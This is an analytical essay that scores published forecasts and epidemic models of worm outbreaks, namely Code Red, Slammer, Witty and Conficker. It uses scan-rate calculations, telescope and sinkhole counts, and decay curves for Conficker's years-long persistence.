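In August 2002, Staniford and colleagues forecast that a worm could attack most vulnerable machines "in well under an hour, possibly less than 15 minutes". They simulated 300,000 vulnerable machines, each making 100 scans a second once infected. A worm with a prepared list of first targets and coordinated scanning took roughly 15 minutes to spread.

With plain random scanning at the same rate, the simulated worm took just under an hour. The formula gives a similar result, since K is 25 per hour and a worm that starts on one machine therefore infects half the population in 30 minutes and 99.99 percent in 52.

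Slammer arrived five months later and infected over 90 percent of its targets within ten minutes. Bradner (2003), in *Doing better than Andy*, wrote that the researchers had met some scepticism and then proved too conservative. That is slightly unfair, because ten minutes is consistent with a forecast of under 15.

Slammer scanned at random, without the simulated worm's target list or coordination, and spread quickly because each infected machine scanned so fast. The early average was about 4,000 scans a second per machine, 40 times the simulated rate. Slammer had only a quarter as many vulnerable machines to find, so its initial growth rate, K, was about ten times that of the simulated random scanner.

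Staniford and colleagues had allowed for this possibility without simulating it, and two of their remarks describe Slammer better than the simulation does. They wrote that a worm should be able to scan at a rate proportional to its bandwidth, and that even poor connections could easily exceed 100 scans a second. When discussing a still faster worm, they also mentioned that copies might slow one another by causing congestion, which they called difficult to analyze.

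They were also right that such a worm would spread faster than people could respond, but the paper did not predict when someone would release one or estimate how likely that was. They also made a more extreme forecast, that a worm that knew almost all its targets in advance could infect them in less than thirty seconds. None of the outbreaks discussed here tests that forecast.

### Small populations and the Witty worm

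Attackers had not considered software with 20,000 or fewer machines online a good target for scanning worms, because a random scan would rarely hit one. In July 2003 Moore and colleagues argued that Slammer had changed this. They wrote that a worm that could infect 75,000 machines in ten minutes could infect 20,000 in under an hour if those were the only vulnerable ones. The formula for K gives an estimate of 38 minutes, because a worm with 20,000 targets takes about 3.75 times as long to spread as one with 75,000.

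The Witty worm provided a test of the idea eight months later, when it attacked firewall software made by Internet Security Systems one day after the flaw became public. Shannon and Moore (2004), in *The Spread of the Witty Worm*, estimated that it infected at most 12,000 machines and found that the number of active ones levelled off after about 45 minutes. This was within the one-hour forecast, and the population was even smaller.

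The worm had a head start. The network telescope recorded 110 infected machines in the first ten seconds and 160 after 30 seconds. Shannon and Moore calculated that a single copy had almost no chance of infecting so many so quickly, and concluded that the attacker had used either a list of targets or machines already under the attacker's control. Errata Security's *The (wrong) theory* (2014) disputes this explanation but not the rapid early spread.

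The SI model can show how much this head start mattered. Infected machines averaged about 970 scans a second at the peak of the spread, so

K = 970 × 12,000 / 2^32 ≈ 0.0027 per second,

or 9.8 per hour.

| Vulnerable machines | Infected at the start | Time to 90% infected |
|---|---|---|
| 12,000 | 160 | 40 min |
| 12,000 | 1 | 71 min |
| 20,000 | 1 | 45 min |

The first row is close to the observed 45 minutes. Without its head start, Witty would have taken more than an hour to infect 12,000 machines. But the forecast was about 20,000 machines, and a worm as fast as Witty could have infected most of them within an hour, starting from a single machine.

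The scan rate comes from the outbreak itself, so this is a consistency check. The result also depends on which average is used. Shannon and Moore's overall average of 357 scans a second would multiply all three times by 2.7. The higher figure is more appropriate for the growth phase, before the worm began crashing large numbers of the machines it infected.

Mikko (2004), writing for the security firm F-Secure in *Witty once more*, thought that 12,000 infected machines was too low a count. Some machines crashed before anyone could detect them, and others sat behind firewalls that hid their scans. If the true number was well above 20,000, Witty would be a weaker test of the forecast about small populations.

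### Scores

In this table, "right" means the outcome was consistent with the forecast as its authors worded it. A dash means they made no forecast of that kind.

| Forecast | Speed | Size | Mechanism | Aftermath |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CERT/CC, 26 July 2001 | Right | — | Right that the worm would restart | Disruption overstated |
| Joint alert, 29 July 2001 | — | — | Wrong about a new mutation | Disruption overstated |
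| Ronald Dick, 30 July 2001 | — | Nearly twice too high | — | Disruption overstated |
| claffy, 30 July 2001 | Too fast | Right | Right that the worm would restart | Right that it would continue past the first day |
| Staniford, 31 July 2001 | Right that it would be slower | Right that it would be smaller | Patching was only part of the reason | — |
| Staniford, 1 August 2001 | Right | About right for machines active together | Right | Right |
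| Staniford and colleagues, August 2002 | Right | — | Wrong in the simulation, right in the remark on bandwidth | Right that people could not respond in time |
| Moore and colleagues, July 2003 | Right | — | Right about fast scanning, silent on a head start | — |

The most accurate forecast was also the latest, and it used a growth rate taken from the outbreak it described. Claffy's forecast of a "few hours", made before the restart, would have been reasonable at July's growth rate (K), since ten machines become 100,000 in about five hours if K is 1.8. She had the right kind of curve but could not have known K.

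### Broader claims

Moore and colleagues also wrote that defenders should treat fast worms as "standard tools in an attacker's arsenal". The Witty worm supported this within a year, but Conficker took weeks to infect millions of machines. Shannon and Moore came closer to predicting Conficker. They wrote that botnets, networks of infected machines under remote control, were a more sinister threat than worms, and that worms would become stealthier and more flexible. Conficker fit that description because its copies regularly checked for new instructions.

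According to Zou and colleagues, a forecast from the traditional epidemic model will "always overestimate" a worm's spread and damage. This is true when K and N are correct, because removal and congestion can only reduce the number of infections. It explains why the logistic curve puts Slammer's peak scan rate about six times too high. In a real forecast, K and N are uncertain, and errors in them can make the forecast too high or too low. With the inputs Chen and colleagues chose for Code Red, the modeled worm spread too slowly. A model that includes removal can also underestimate a worm, as Witty lasted longer than the SIR curve that Zou later fitted to it.

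Zou and colleagues also claimed that human countermeasures "eventually eliminate" worms. They gave no deadline, so a worm's survival can't disprove the claim, but the early record offers little support for it. Code Red's July outbreak and CodeRedII both ended on dates set in their code, and Witty declined mainly because it destroyed the machines it ran on. Code Red was still returning in 2002, and Conficker was still around years after its release.

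### Missing forecasts and missing worms

Eight forecasts are too few for a success rate, and they are not a fair sample because people have more reason to republish a forecast that came true. Programmer Steve Gibson's website, GRC, introduces his late-July warning about Code Red as having come true "in spades". The Slammer paper credits the 2002 forecast, which three of its six authors had made. The credit is deserved, but nobody had the same reason to keep track of failed forecasts of how fast worms would spread.

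The worms are also a selected group. Zou and colleagues note that new viruses and worms appear almost every day but few spread seriously. Researchers fitted curves to the ones that had already spread, so a model that forecast an epidemic every time would look good on this record. The SI model is one such model because it always predicts full infection.

Worms that died out, as the SIR model predicts when R0 is below 1, would be more informative, but they leave almost nothing to measure. Before Code Red, CAIDA's telescope was picking up between 100 and 600 scanning machines in every two-hour period. A worm that infected a few dozen machines and then died out could have gone unnoticed among them.

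## Models of Conficker's growth through several routes of infection

Code Red and Slammer spread only by scanning random addresses, so a model could use a single growth rate, K, for every copy. Conficker also scanned nearby addresses, and from the end of December 2008 it spread through shared folders and USB sticks as well. How many machines a copy infected therefore depended on where its own machine was and what people plugged into it.

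### CodeRedII's preference for nearby addresses

CodeRedII had raised the same problem in August 2001. According to Staniford and colleagues, each copy picked its targets as follows:

- with probability 3/8, an address in its own block of 65,536 (2^16)
- with probability 1/2, an address in its own block of 16.8 million (2^24)
- with probability 1/8, any address on the Internet.

Suppose a copy makes r scans an hour, and v, w and u are the numbers of clean vulnerable machines in the small block, the large block and the whole Internet. It then finds

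r (3/8 · v/2^16 + 1/2 · w/2^24 + 1/8 · u/2^32)

victims an hour. If vulnerable machines are spread evenly, the three fractions are equal and the worm grows at first exactly like a random scanner. But they are not spread evenly. With 360,000 vulnerable machines in all, the average small block has five or six. In a block with 100, and average numbers elsewhere, a copy at first finds victims about seven times as fast as a random scanner. Once all 100 are infected, its rate drops to five eighths of a random scanner's.

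Staniford and colleagues wrote that local preference made an analytic model "significantly more difficult", because the model has to include where the vulnerable machines are. The data were also harder to interpret, since Code Red was still active when CodeRedII appeared.

One solution is to replace K with a table of rates. Let K_ij be the number of machines in group i that one infected machine in group j infects per hour while all of group i is clean. If group i has I_i infected machines, which are a share a_i of its vulnerable ones, then

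dI_i/dt = (1 − a_i) Σ_j K_ij I_j − γ I_i.

While targets are plentiful, the worm's growth rate settles at the largest eigenvalue of the table minus γ, provided the worm can get from any group to any other. Until then, it depends on which groups the worm infected first. A model with ten groups needs 100 rates. A modeller could calculate the rates for scanning from the worm's code and a census of vulnerable machines. The rates for shared folders and USB sticks also require data on people's passwords and on how often they carry sticks between machines.

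### Conficker's first months

CAIDA had been recording scans of port 445, the port Conficker attacked, since 23 October 2008. Before 21 November its telescope detected at most 3,222 scanning addresses an hour. That day the count rose along an S-shaped curve to 114,911 in the hour from 17:00 UTC. The highest hourly count of the year, 145,586, came on 1 December.

Conficker A caused all of this growth. It scanned its own local network, random Internet addresses, and the addresses near machines it had already infected, covering each victim's block of 256 addresses and the ten blocks before it.

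Scanning rose again from 29 December, when Conficker B appeared. At that time CAIDA had data only from a smaller telescope, so these counts aren't comparable with November's. When someone plugged in a USB stick that B had infected, Windows offered an option labelled "Open folder to view files", and choosing it started the worm. Porras and colleagues thought USB sticks and shared folders might largely explain B's success. However, B also shut down antivirus programs, so its copies may simply have survived longer.

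Conficker's A and B variants both spread by themselves. The third variant, C, could also reach a machine as an update to B (Leder and Werner, 2009, *Know Your Enemy*). The number of machines with C could therefore grow without any new machine becoming infected, and fitting an epidemic model to that growth would count updates as infections.

### Why estimates of its size differed by millions

Shin, Gu and colleagues (2011), in *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Conficker*, cite reports of 7 to 15 million infected machines, and their own sinkhole logged 24.9 million addresses in eight days. Porras and colleagues thought the press figures of early 2009 were most likely too high. Much of the disagreement arises because people counted over different lengths of time.

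| Period | Length of count | Distinct addresses |
|---|---|---|
| 21 November 2008, from 17:00 UTC | 1 hour | 114,911 |
| 21 November 2008 | 1 day | 430,135 |
| Late November to December 2008 | About 5 weeks | Over 1.5 million |
| To late January 2009, Conficker A | About 2 months | Over 4.7 million |
| To late January 2009, Conficker B | About 1 month | 6.7 million |
| 1 to 8 January 2010 | 8 days | 24.9 million |

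The first two rows come from the same telescope on the same day, yet the daily count is almost four times the hourly one. Zhang, Zhou and Chain (2015) made the daily count in *Hybrid Epidemics*, after excluding addresses that had already been scanning earlier in the month. Some of the difference reflects real changes during the day, because the worm was still spreading and people were switching machines on and off. The next three rows are cumulative totals from Porras and colleagues, which can only rise. They estimate that Conficker A's active population in early February was less than a quarter of its cumulative total.

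Address changes inflate the counts taken over longer periods the most. In the data of Shin and colleagues, one Chinese provider's domain accounted for 1.7 million addresses, and over 99 percent of these had the word "dynamic" in their names. Shared addresses lower the counts, and they cite an estimate that 34 to 45 percent of DSL networks put several machines behind one address. Converting any of these totals into a number of machines requires knowing the size of both effects.

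### The hybrid model of the first day

Zhang and colleagues modelled Conficker's spread on 21 November 2008. Only Conficker A existed then, and it didn't spread through shared folders or USB sticks, so their model leaves those routes out. The model treats each address as one machine and divides the Internet into subnets of 256 addresses. In each ten-minute step, an infected machine directs a share α_g of its scans at the whole Internet, α_l at its own subnet and α_n at ten neighbouring subnets. Each kind of scan has its own β, the probability that an infected machine using only that kind would infect a given vulnerable machine within its reach during one step.

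Let M be the number of subnets with vulnerable machines, and m the average number of such subnets among ten neighbours. If I machines are infected, the average subnet has I/M of them. A susceptible machine escapes infection during one step with probability

P = (1 − α_g β_g)^I × (1 − α_l β_l)^(I/M) × (1 − α_n β_n)^(m I/M).

The numbers of susceptible, infected and recovered machines then change as follows:

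S(t+1) = P S(t)

I(t+1) = I(t) + (1 − P) S(t) − γ I(t)

R(t+1) = R(t) + γ I(t).

The data came from CAIDA's telescope. Zhang and colleagues counted an address as infected from its first recorded scan to its last that day, and as recovered after that. The 430,135 addresses lay in 92,267 subnets, an average of 4.7 per subnet. The value of m was 4.3.

To separate the routes, they attributed each new infection to local scanning if a machine in the same subnet was already infected. If none was, but there was an infected machine in the ten neighbouring subnets, they attributed it to neighbourhood scanning, and otherwise to random scanning. They used these counts to calculate an infection rate for each route, then used the rates and the number of addresses each route covers to calculate the mix of scans. The last column below, calculated from their values, gives each route's contribution to R0.

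| Route | Share of scans | β per 10 minutes | Share of new infections | Part of R0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole Internet | 89.1% | 0.000000077 | 16% | 0.46 |
| Own subnet | 5.3% | 0.32 | 61% | 1.25 |
| Ten neighbouring subnets | 5.6% | 0.032 | 23% | 0.56 |

The removal rate was 0.064 per step, so an average infection lasted 156 minutes. The calculated scan rate was about eight a minute.

Zhang and colleagues then started the equations from the 04:00 counts of 3,945 infected and 2,291 recovered machines, and reported that the curves closely matched the data. They compared the two by eye and gave no measure of error. They used parameters averaged over 04:00 to 16:00 on the same day, so the model was fitted to the data and did not forecast them.

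They also simulated other mixes of scanning methods on an artificial network of 100,000 subnets with five vulnerable machines each. Neither random scanning nor own-subnet scanning caused an outbreak alone, but a mix of 80 percent random and 20 percent own-subnet scanning caused a large, fast one. Neighbourhood scanning alone caused a large but very slow outbreak. The most contagious mix was 40 percent random, 20 percent own-subnet and 40 percent neighbourhood scanning. They called Conficker "critically hybrid", meaning it needed the combination of methods to succeed.

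### Whether other mixes would fit as well

Infinitely many other mixes would produce exactly the same curve. All three exponents in the formula for P are proportional to I, so P can be written as q^I, where

q = (1 − α_g β_g) × (1 − α_l β_l)^(1/M) × (1 − α_n β_n)^(m/M).

The routes of infection affect the curve only through one number, q. With the published values, the equations are an ordinary SIR model in ten-minute steps, with a K of 0.87 per hour, a removal rate of 0.38 per hour and an R0 of 2.3. A model of a worm that only scanned at random would fit equally well with the same K.

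The equations and the simulation also give different results. For a worm that scans only its own subnet, the equations give an R0 of about 28 because they treat infected machines as evenly spread over all subnets. In the simulation, this worm never leaves the subnets where it starts. The simulation is more realistic, but the match with the telescope data tests only the equations.

#### The rule for attributing infections

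The evidence for the mix therefore comes from the attribution rule, which becomes less reliable as the worm spreads. A typical victim had about 24 other vulnerable machines in its own subnet and the neighbouring ones. Once 10 percent of machines were infected, the chance that at least one of those 24 was infected was 92 percent. The rule would then attribute almost every infection to a nearby machine, even if the worm had scanned only at random.

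If infections were purely random, the rule would still attribute about 90 percent of them to nearby machines, averaged over 04:00 to 16:00 using the model's own curve. Zhang and colleagues found 84 percent. For the victim's own subnet alone, the rule would attribute about 41 percent, and they found 61 percent. That excess could reflect local spread, but it could also arise because some subnets had far more vulnerable machines than others.

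CAIDA tested this more directly, using the fact that Conficker's random scans could reach only a quarter of all addresses. Before the outbreak, about 25 percent of the addresses scanning port 445 were in that quarter. Among new addresses seen scanning between 01:30 and 05:00 UTC on 21 November, over 70 percent were, so CAIDA concluded that random scanning was the main route of infection at that stage.

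This result gives a rough lower limit on the share of infections caused by random scanning. In a scan record that CAIDA published, the second and fourth numbers of every target address are below 128, which fits a generator that can reach only a quarter of all addresses. A machine infected from its own or a neighbouring subnet usually has the same second number as its attacker, but its fourth number has only about an even chance of being below 128. If random scanning had caused 16 percent of infections, about 58 percent of victims would have been in the reachable quarter. For that share to be 70 percent, random scanning must have caused about 40 percent of infections. The random share may have been lower later in the day, since CAIDA's figure declined after its early peak.

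#### The scan rate

The same record casts doubt on the rate of eight scans a minute. The infected machine scanned 12 telescope addresses in 67 seconds. The telescope receives one in 256 random scans, so the machine was making about 45 scans a second. Its packet counter rose by 5,375 in that time, or about 40 attempts a second at two packets per attempt.

This was one machine, and others scanned much less. But if even one in a hundred machines had scanned this fast, the average would be over three times the model's value. The low estimate probably comes from the model's assumption that every scan of a vulnerable machine infects it. If firewalls blocked most scans from outside, Conficker must have made many more random scans than in the model, and their share must have been above 89 percent.

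#### Whether Conficker needed the combination

Zhang and colleagues argue that random scanning alone would have failed because its infection rate was "many orders of magnitude smaller" than the recovery rate. But β_g is the chance of infecting one particular machine, and there were 430,135 to find. Multiplying the two gives 0.033 infections per step, compared with a removal rate of 0.064. Random scanning alone therefore has an R0 of 0.52, which is below the threshold by a factor of two. (For the same reason, about one random scan in 2,500 would have found a victim at the start, not one in more than 10 million, as they write.)

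If infections had lasted five hours on average instead of 156 minutes, random scanning alone would have been enough. Infections probably did last longer than 156 minutes. That estimate is based on the first and last scans the telescope recorded in one day, so a machine switched off for the night counts as recovered. An infected machine sending eight scans a minute would also have reached the telescope only once every 35 minutes, so the telescope would have missed the beginning and end of most infections.

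#### Data not used in the fit

The model fails when tested on data from the rest of November. If its equations are run past midnight, they leave only a few dozen machines infected by the end of 22 November, whereas CAIDA's hourly counts stayed high and peaked on 1 December. The model treats recovered machines as permanently immune, but many had probably only been switched off or changed address. Leder and Werner also mention organisations whose machines caught the worm again after cleaning.

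Even on the first day, about 70,000 of the 430,135 machines would still be uninfected at midnight according to the equations, although all of them were in the data because they had scanned the telescope that day. Zhang and colleagues intended the model for the early outbreak, where these errors matter less, but they also used it to compare how long outbreaks with different mixes would last. Those durations depend directly on the doubtful recovery rate.

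According to Porras and colleagues, the requests that Conficker sent to its controllers included the number of machines the sender had infected. A sinkhole receiving these requests could therefore measure transmission almost directly, although a single total would not distinguish nearby victims from distant ones.

### Victims in neighbouring networks

Shin and colleagues used their sinkhole data from January 2010 to study where Conficker's victims were. Three ranges of addresses contained about 87 percent of the victims. In one block of 65,536 addresses belonging to a Vietnamese provider, 40,278 had appeared in the sinkhole, or 61 percent, compared with 0.6 percent for the whole Internet. The two largest networks, both Chinese, had 17 percent of all victims according to the paper's table, but 28 percent according to its text.

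A single K assumes uniform mixing, in which every infected machine is equally likely to infect every vulnerable one. Random scanning comes close to this however the victims are distributed, but the spread of a worm that prefers nearby addresses depends heavily on how its victims are clustered. A local scan in the Vietnamese block could have been about a hundred times as likely as a random scan to find a victim, while local scans in many other blocks would have found almost nothing.

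Shin and colleagues also tested whether neighbouring subnets had similar numbers of victims. They grouped subnets that shared the first two numbers of their addresses and lay within 100 kilometres of each other, then divided the variance of the victim counts in each group by their mean. A ratio below one means that the counts are more alike than they would be if infections were random and independent. The ratio was below one in 73 percent of 85,246 groups, and in 67 percent when they raised the distance limit to 300 kilometres. They inferred that Conficker had spread mainly by infecting nearby machines.

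The test shows that neighbouring subnets were alike, but not how the worm reached them. Neighbouring subnets often belong to one provider, whose customers may have similar software and patching habits. Porras and colleagues noticed that infections were dense in regions where unregistered copies of Windows were common and people seldom installed patches. Even a worm that scanned only at random would have left clusters there. Some providers also reassign addresses, so the same infected machines appear in several subnets during an eight-day count, which makes the subnets look more alike.

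Researchers would need two things to distinguish local spread from clustered vulnerability: the order in which machines became infected and a list of vulnerable machines that were never infected. The sinkhole data, collected more than a year after the outbreak began, contain neither. The telescope recorded the approximate order of infection for the first day, but it did not identify the vulnerable machines that stayed uninfected.

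## Conficker's persistence in years of sinkhole records

In September 2014, almost six years after its release, Conficker was still running on nearly a million machines, according to Asghari and colleagues at Delft University of Technology. Its makers had long since abandoned it, and Microsoft had released a patch before the worm appeared. DomainTools' *Conficker and a Brief Tutorial on Working With SIE Channel 80* (2015) called the worm's survival surprising, given the "heroic efforts" against it.

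Conficker's persistence is consistent with all three basic epidemic models. The SI model predicts permanent infection, SIS allows an endemic equilibrium, and SIR predicts extinction at a speed that depends on the removal rate. If owners clean 1 percent of infected machines each week and there are no new infections, 5 million infections take about 30 years to disappear.

People who expected a quicker end relied on assumptions about removal. Zou and colleagues, who wrote that human countermeasures eventually eliminate worms, assumed that a patched or cleaned machine would probably be immune. DomainTools was surprised because defenders had put in so much work. Asghari and colleagues expected national cleanup centres to speed up the decline. The Conficker Working Group, the alliance of companies and researchers that cut the worm off from its makers, was already less hopeful. Chapman (2011) reported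 in *Headless Conficker worm lives in computers* that the group considered its inability to clean up infected machines its biggest failure. None of them gave a date or a rate, so there is no forecast to score.

### Six years of sinkhole logs

The Conficker Working Group registered or blocked the domains that Conficker's copies tried to contact each day, and its sinkholes logged the machines that connected. Asghari and colleagues had logs from February 2009 to September 2014. They traced each IP address to a country and a network, and studied 62 countries. The logs are unusually good evidence on removal because they cover most of the infected machines rather than a sample. The worm's makers also lost control of it early, so later changes in the number of infections mostly reflect what owners did with their machines.

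The sinkholes logged 223 million distinct IP addresses in 2009 and 120 million in 2013, but these totals don't show how many machines were infected, because a machine's address can change. A German customer's address typically changed every 24 hours, while a Dutch customer could keep one for months, so a weekly count would make Germany look much more heavily infected than the Netherlands. The researchers therefore counted the distinct addresses in each hour and averaged the results.

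An hourly count misses infected machines that are switched off or don't contact the sinkhole in that hour, so it captures an unknown fraction of the total. If that fraction stays the same, the counts still show the correct percentage decline. If people used their infected machines less each year, the fraction would shrink and the counts would fall faster than the number of infected machines. The paper doesn't explain how the figure of nearly a million machines relates to the hourly counts. If it is an hourly count, the true number was higher.

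The researchers excluded India, where providers put many customers behind shared addresses, and Malaysia, where counts dropped and fluctuated for months, probably because someone there was filtering the traffic. Sinkhole failures caused sudden drops in other countries' counts, so the researchers compared each week's worldwide count with the median of the surrounding two months and discarded the 10 percent of weeks that differed most. To compare countries of different sizes, they divided each country's count by its number of broadband subscribers.

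### The growth-and-decay curve

In every country the number of infected machines rose, levelled off for a while and then slowly fell. Asghari and colleagues described this with a logistic curve up to a peak at time t_P and an exponential decline after it:

B(t) = L / (1 + e^(−r(t − t0))) before t_P

B(t) = H e^(−δ(t − t_P)) from t_P onwards.

B is the number of infected machines, r is the growth rate, t0 is the midpoint of the growth, and L is the ceiling B would eventually reach. H is the height of the first curve at t_P, so that the two parts join. The decay rate, δ, is the proportional loss per week.

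The median decay rate was 0.009 a week, which means that the number of infected machines fell by 37 percent a year. The half-life is

ln 2 / 0.009 ≈ 77 weeks,

or about 18 months. In the countries with slow cleanup, where δ was around 0.005, the half-life was 32 months. In the fastest it was less than a year. All these half-lives come from hourly counts in one set of logs, which makes them more reliable than a half-life calculated from two press figures.

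Peak heights varied much more, from 0.01 percent of broadband subscribers to over 1 percent, with a median of 0.1 percent. Most peaks came around the last weeks of 2010. Countries with faster growth tended to peak earlier, so the researchers thought early peaks came from the worm running out of machines to infect sooner rather than from good cleanup.

The curves fit closely, with an R² between 0.95 and 1 in every country. That is less impressive than it sounds, since five adjustable numbers can follow almost any smooth rise and fall. The better evidence for exponential decay is that on a logarithmic scale the last phase is close to a straight line. A constant percentage of the infected machines disappeared each week, with no sign of one event, such as an arrest or a new patch, that cleaned many at once. (China was an exception. Its count fell sharply near the end of 2010, possibly because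 machines moved to a newer type of Internet address that the sinkholes couldn't see.)

The researchers reported each estimate plus or minus two standard errors, and warned that these ranges have no exact interpretation. The ranges are probably too narrow, because most infected machines contacted the sinkhole about once a day, so neighbouring weeks contain largely the same machines. The growth rates are less certain than the decay rates because the logs begin more than two months after the outbreak. The worm was already near its peak in Pakistan and Ukraine by then, so the researchers ignored the growth estimates for those two countries.

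The researchers also tried the SIR model, which fitted reasonably well but worse than the two-part curve in almost every country. SIR curves bend gradually at the top, but infections in countries such as Hungary and South Africa went abruptly from growth to decline. For some countries, several combinations of SIR parameters fitted equally well, so the researchers couldn't interpret any of them. They also knew that infection and removal rates were unlikely to stay constant for six years, as the model assumes, and that cleaned machines did catch Conficker again, which the model doesn't allow.

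The two-part curve avoids these problems because it assumes nothing about how the worm spreads. It matches the abrupt peaks only because the formula switches at t_P, and it can't explain why the switch happened. Because the curve only describes the record, its fit isn't evidence for epidemic theory.

### Later counts and the claim of a steady level

A decline of 37 percent a year is less than 1 percent a week, so over short periods it is easy to mistake for an endemic equilibrium.

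DomainTools wrote in October 2015 that the traffic from infected machines had "largely plateaued", which is compatible with slow decay. The traffic averaged about 7 megabits a second and varied by a megabit or two during the day. At the median decay rate, it would have fallen by only about 0.8 megabits a second in three months, too little to see without averaging.

Rodney Joffe, who had led the Working Group, made a stronger claim in May 2017. He told PC Authority, in *Forgotten Conficker worm resurfaces to infect systems with WannaCry*, that there had been around 600,000 infections a year for at least five years, with newly infected machines replacing retired ones. The total would then have stayed roughly constant. But at the median decay rate, the number of infected machines fell by about two thirds between May 2012 and September 2014, so his figure can't describe the same quantity over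 the same years. He may still be right that the worm was infecting new machines, because the total can shrink while that happens.

The other published figures are hard to use because people counted different things. In February 2009, F-Secure was logging 2.1 to 2.5 million addresses at its own sinkhole. That spring, Kaspersky Lab found only 200,652 addresses in 24 hours on the peer-to-peer network that the newest variant used, according to eWeek's *Conficker infection analysis turns spotlight on number of compromises*. By 24 July, the Working Group's data showed over 5.5 million active addresses, InternetNews' *Researchers* reported. Later, in *Shadowserver's Conficker may be forgotten, but it's not gone*, the Shadowserver Foundation, which collects sinkhole data, described a botnet of 6.5 million nodes. When Shadowserver published its statistics, it warned that one address might not be one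 infection, according to Dark Reading's *Russia, U.S., and Ukraine are home to highest numbers of Conficker-infected IP*.

Kaldata's *Conficker* reports that products from the security firm Trend Micro detected the worm 290,000 times in 2015, 300,000 times in 2016 and 330,000 times in 2017 up to the date of the report. The rise doesn't necessarily mean that more machines were infected, because one infected machine can trigger many detections on its neighbours, and the total also depends on how many customers the firm has. A botnet can also rank high with few addresses. Conficker was the third-largest botnet family in Hong Kong in the first quarter of 2019 with 565 addresses, according to HKCERT, the territory's computer emergency centre.

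*Report Details Why the Conficker Botnet Was Abandoned* (Bekker, 2019) gives the latest worldwide estimate, of up to 500,000 machines still infected. Shadowserver is the most natural source for a newer figure, since its *Dashboard overview* describes public charts of the addresses that contact its sinkholes, sorted by malware family. That figure would count addresses, so it would need converting before it could be compared with the Delft series.

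The table compares the main worldwide estimates with the values exponential decay would give if the September 2014 figure were one million. The third column uses the median decay rate, and the fourth uses the rate of the slower countries.

| Date | Published estimate | At 0.009 a week | At 0.005 a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2011 (Chapman) | over 5 million | 5.6 million | 2.6 million |
| Late 2011 (Microsoft) | 3.2 million | 4.1 million | 2.2 million |
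| September 2014 (Asghari and colleagues) | nearly 1 million | 1 million | 1 million |
| October 2015 (DomainTools) | over 700,000 | 610,000 | 760,000 |
| May 2017 (PC Authority) | about 600,000 | 290,000 | 500,000 |
| July 2019 (Bekker) | up to 500,000 | 110,000 | 290,000 |

Up to 2015, the estimates roughly match what the median rate predicts. After that they exceed the prediction, by a factor of two in 2017 and nearly five in 2019. Some of the excess may come from people repeating old numbers, since neither source explains how anyone arrived at them. But the decline probably did slow. If each country's infections fall at their own constant rate, countries with slow cleanup make up a growing share of the total, so the worldwide rate of decline approaches the slowest country's. The same thing happens within a country if some owners are more careful than others. This is probably also why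 Witty lasted longer than its SIR curve predicted.

A decline that slows in this way can look like an equilibrium for years. Distinguishing the two would require hourly counts from the same sinkholes after 2014, or a record of when each machine first contacted a sinkhole.

### What the SIS model would have predicted

The decay rate in the sinkhole logs is a net figure. Dividing the SIS equation by the infected share i gives

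δ = γ − K(1 − i),

where γ is the removal rate and the last term is the number of new infections per infected machine. Owners may therefore have cleaned more than 0.9 percent of infected machines a week, with reinfection making up part of the loss.

Suppose first that 0.9 percent a week was the whole removal rate and that Conficker still spread as it had on its first day, when the fitted K was 0.87 per hour, or 146 per week. The equilibrium share would be

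i* = 1 − 0.009/146 ≈ 0.99994.

Practically every vulnerable machine would be infected. A machine cleaned of the worm but still vulnerable would be reinfected in little more than an hour on average. Even if transmission were a thousand times weaker, 94 percent of vulnerable machines would be infected at equilibrium.

Transmission was much weaker by then. With a K of 0.87 per hour, the worm would have grown from 10 to 90 percent of its ceiling in five hours, but most countries didn't peak until around the end of 2010. If that growth took a year, K was about 0.09 per week, and even at that rate, 90 percent of vulnerable machines would be infected at equilibrium.

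So an SIS model with constant parameters can produce a high plateau, but it can't then produce a fall of more than 80 percent in under four years, which is what the median decay rate implies. At least one parameter must have changed. The equilibrium number of infected machines is N(1 − γ/K), which leaves these possibilities:

- The vulnerable population, N, shrank. If K stayed well above γ, nearly all the remaining vulnerable machines were infected, and the sinkhole logs recorded how fast people retired or protected them. Cleaning a machine without protecting it made little difference.
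- Transmission weakened until K was below γ. The worm then hardly replaced its losses, and the logs recorded how fast people cleaned or retired infected machines.

Both give a roughly exponential decline, and the two can be combined. When K depends on N, as it does for a scanning worm, a shrinking population also weakens transmission. (A rising removal rate could in principle end a plateau too, but with K at 0.09 per week it would have had to increase tenfold to bring the worm below the threshold.)

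Researchers could have distinguished between the two explanations by connecting clean, unpatched machines to ordinary networks in, say, 2013 and recording how long they took to become infected. Infection within a few hours or days would have pointed to a shrinking population, while infection only after many months would have pointed to weak transmission.

Asghari and colleagues interpret the plateau as saturation, meaning that all vulnerable computers were infected. This can only be true if "vulnerable" is defined narrowly. They mention that a third of all machines still lacked the patch in January 2009, but at the peak the median country had one infected machine for every thousand broadband subscribers. Hourly counts understate the number of infected machines, but hardly by the factor of several hundred needed to explain the difference. Most of the unpatched machines must have been behind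 firewalls or home routers, or their owners must have patched them by 2010.

### Why the machines stayed infected

The best-supported explanation for Conficker's persistence is that owners neglected infected computers. The worm attacked Windows XP and Vista but not Windows 7, so replacing an old computer removed a possible host. Asghari and colleagues compared how quickly Conficker and the market share of XP and Vista declined from January 2011 to June 2013. In many countries Conficker declined more slowly than the market share, so people with infected machines were less likely than average to replace them. Across countries, the two rates of decline were weakly correlated, at 0.26.

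The comparison is biased because the market shares came from visits to some three million websites. A computer that runs a till or sits forgotten in a storeroom can contact a sinkhole every day without visiting any website. Such machines would make Conficker seem to outlast Windows XP even if their owners replaced them no later than other owners of the same equipment. ITworld's *Famous malware threats* gives hospital scanners as a typical example of equipment that nobody can upgrade.

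In the countries without national cleanup centres, 81 percent of infected machines in 2010 and 75 percent in 2013 were on the networks of retail Internet providers, which mostly serve homes and small businesses. The share fell because infections on other networks, such as those of companies and universities, lasted somewhat longer. A well-run network could still remove the worm almost completely. Jisc, which runs the British academic network, switched off its Conficker monitoring because it was producing only a handful of alerts a day (Jisc 2014).

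Disabled updates help explain both Conficker's spread and its survival. The worm turned off Windows updates and antivirus products and blocked security firms' websites, so infected machines did not repair themselves. Many people with unlicensed copies of Windows had already turned updates off, fearing that Microsoft would disable their software. Asghari and colleagues divided each country's infection peak by its share of XP and Vista users and related the result to software piracy and an index of computing and telecommunications development. The two factors explained 78 percent of the variation. Peaks were 5.5 times as high in countries with high piracy (one standard deviation above the mean) as in those with low piracy (one below), with a range of about 3 to 9 at two standard errors either way. Peaks were 2.2 times as high in countries with low development.

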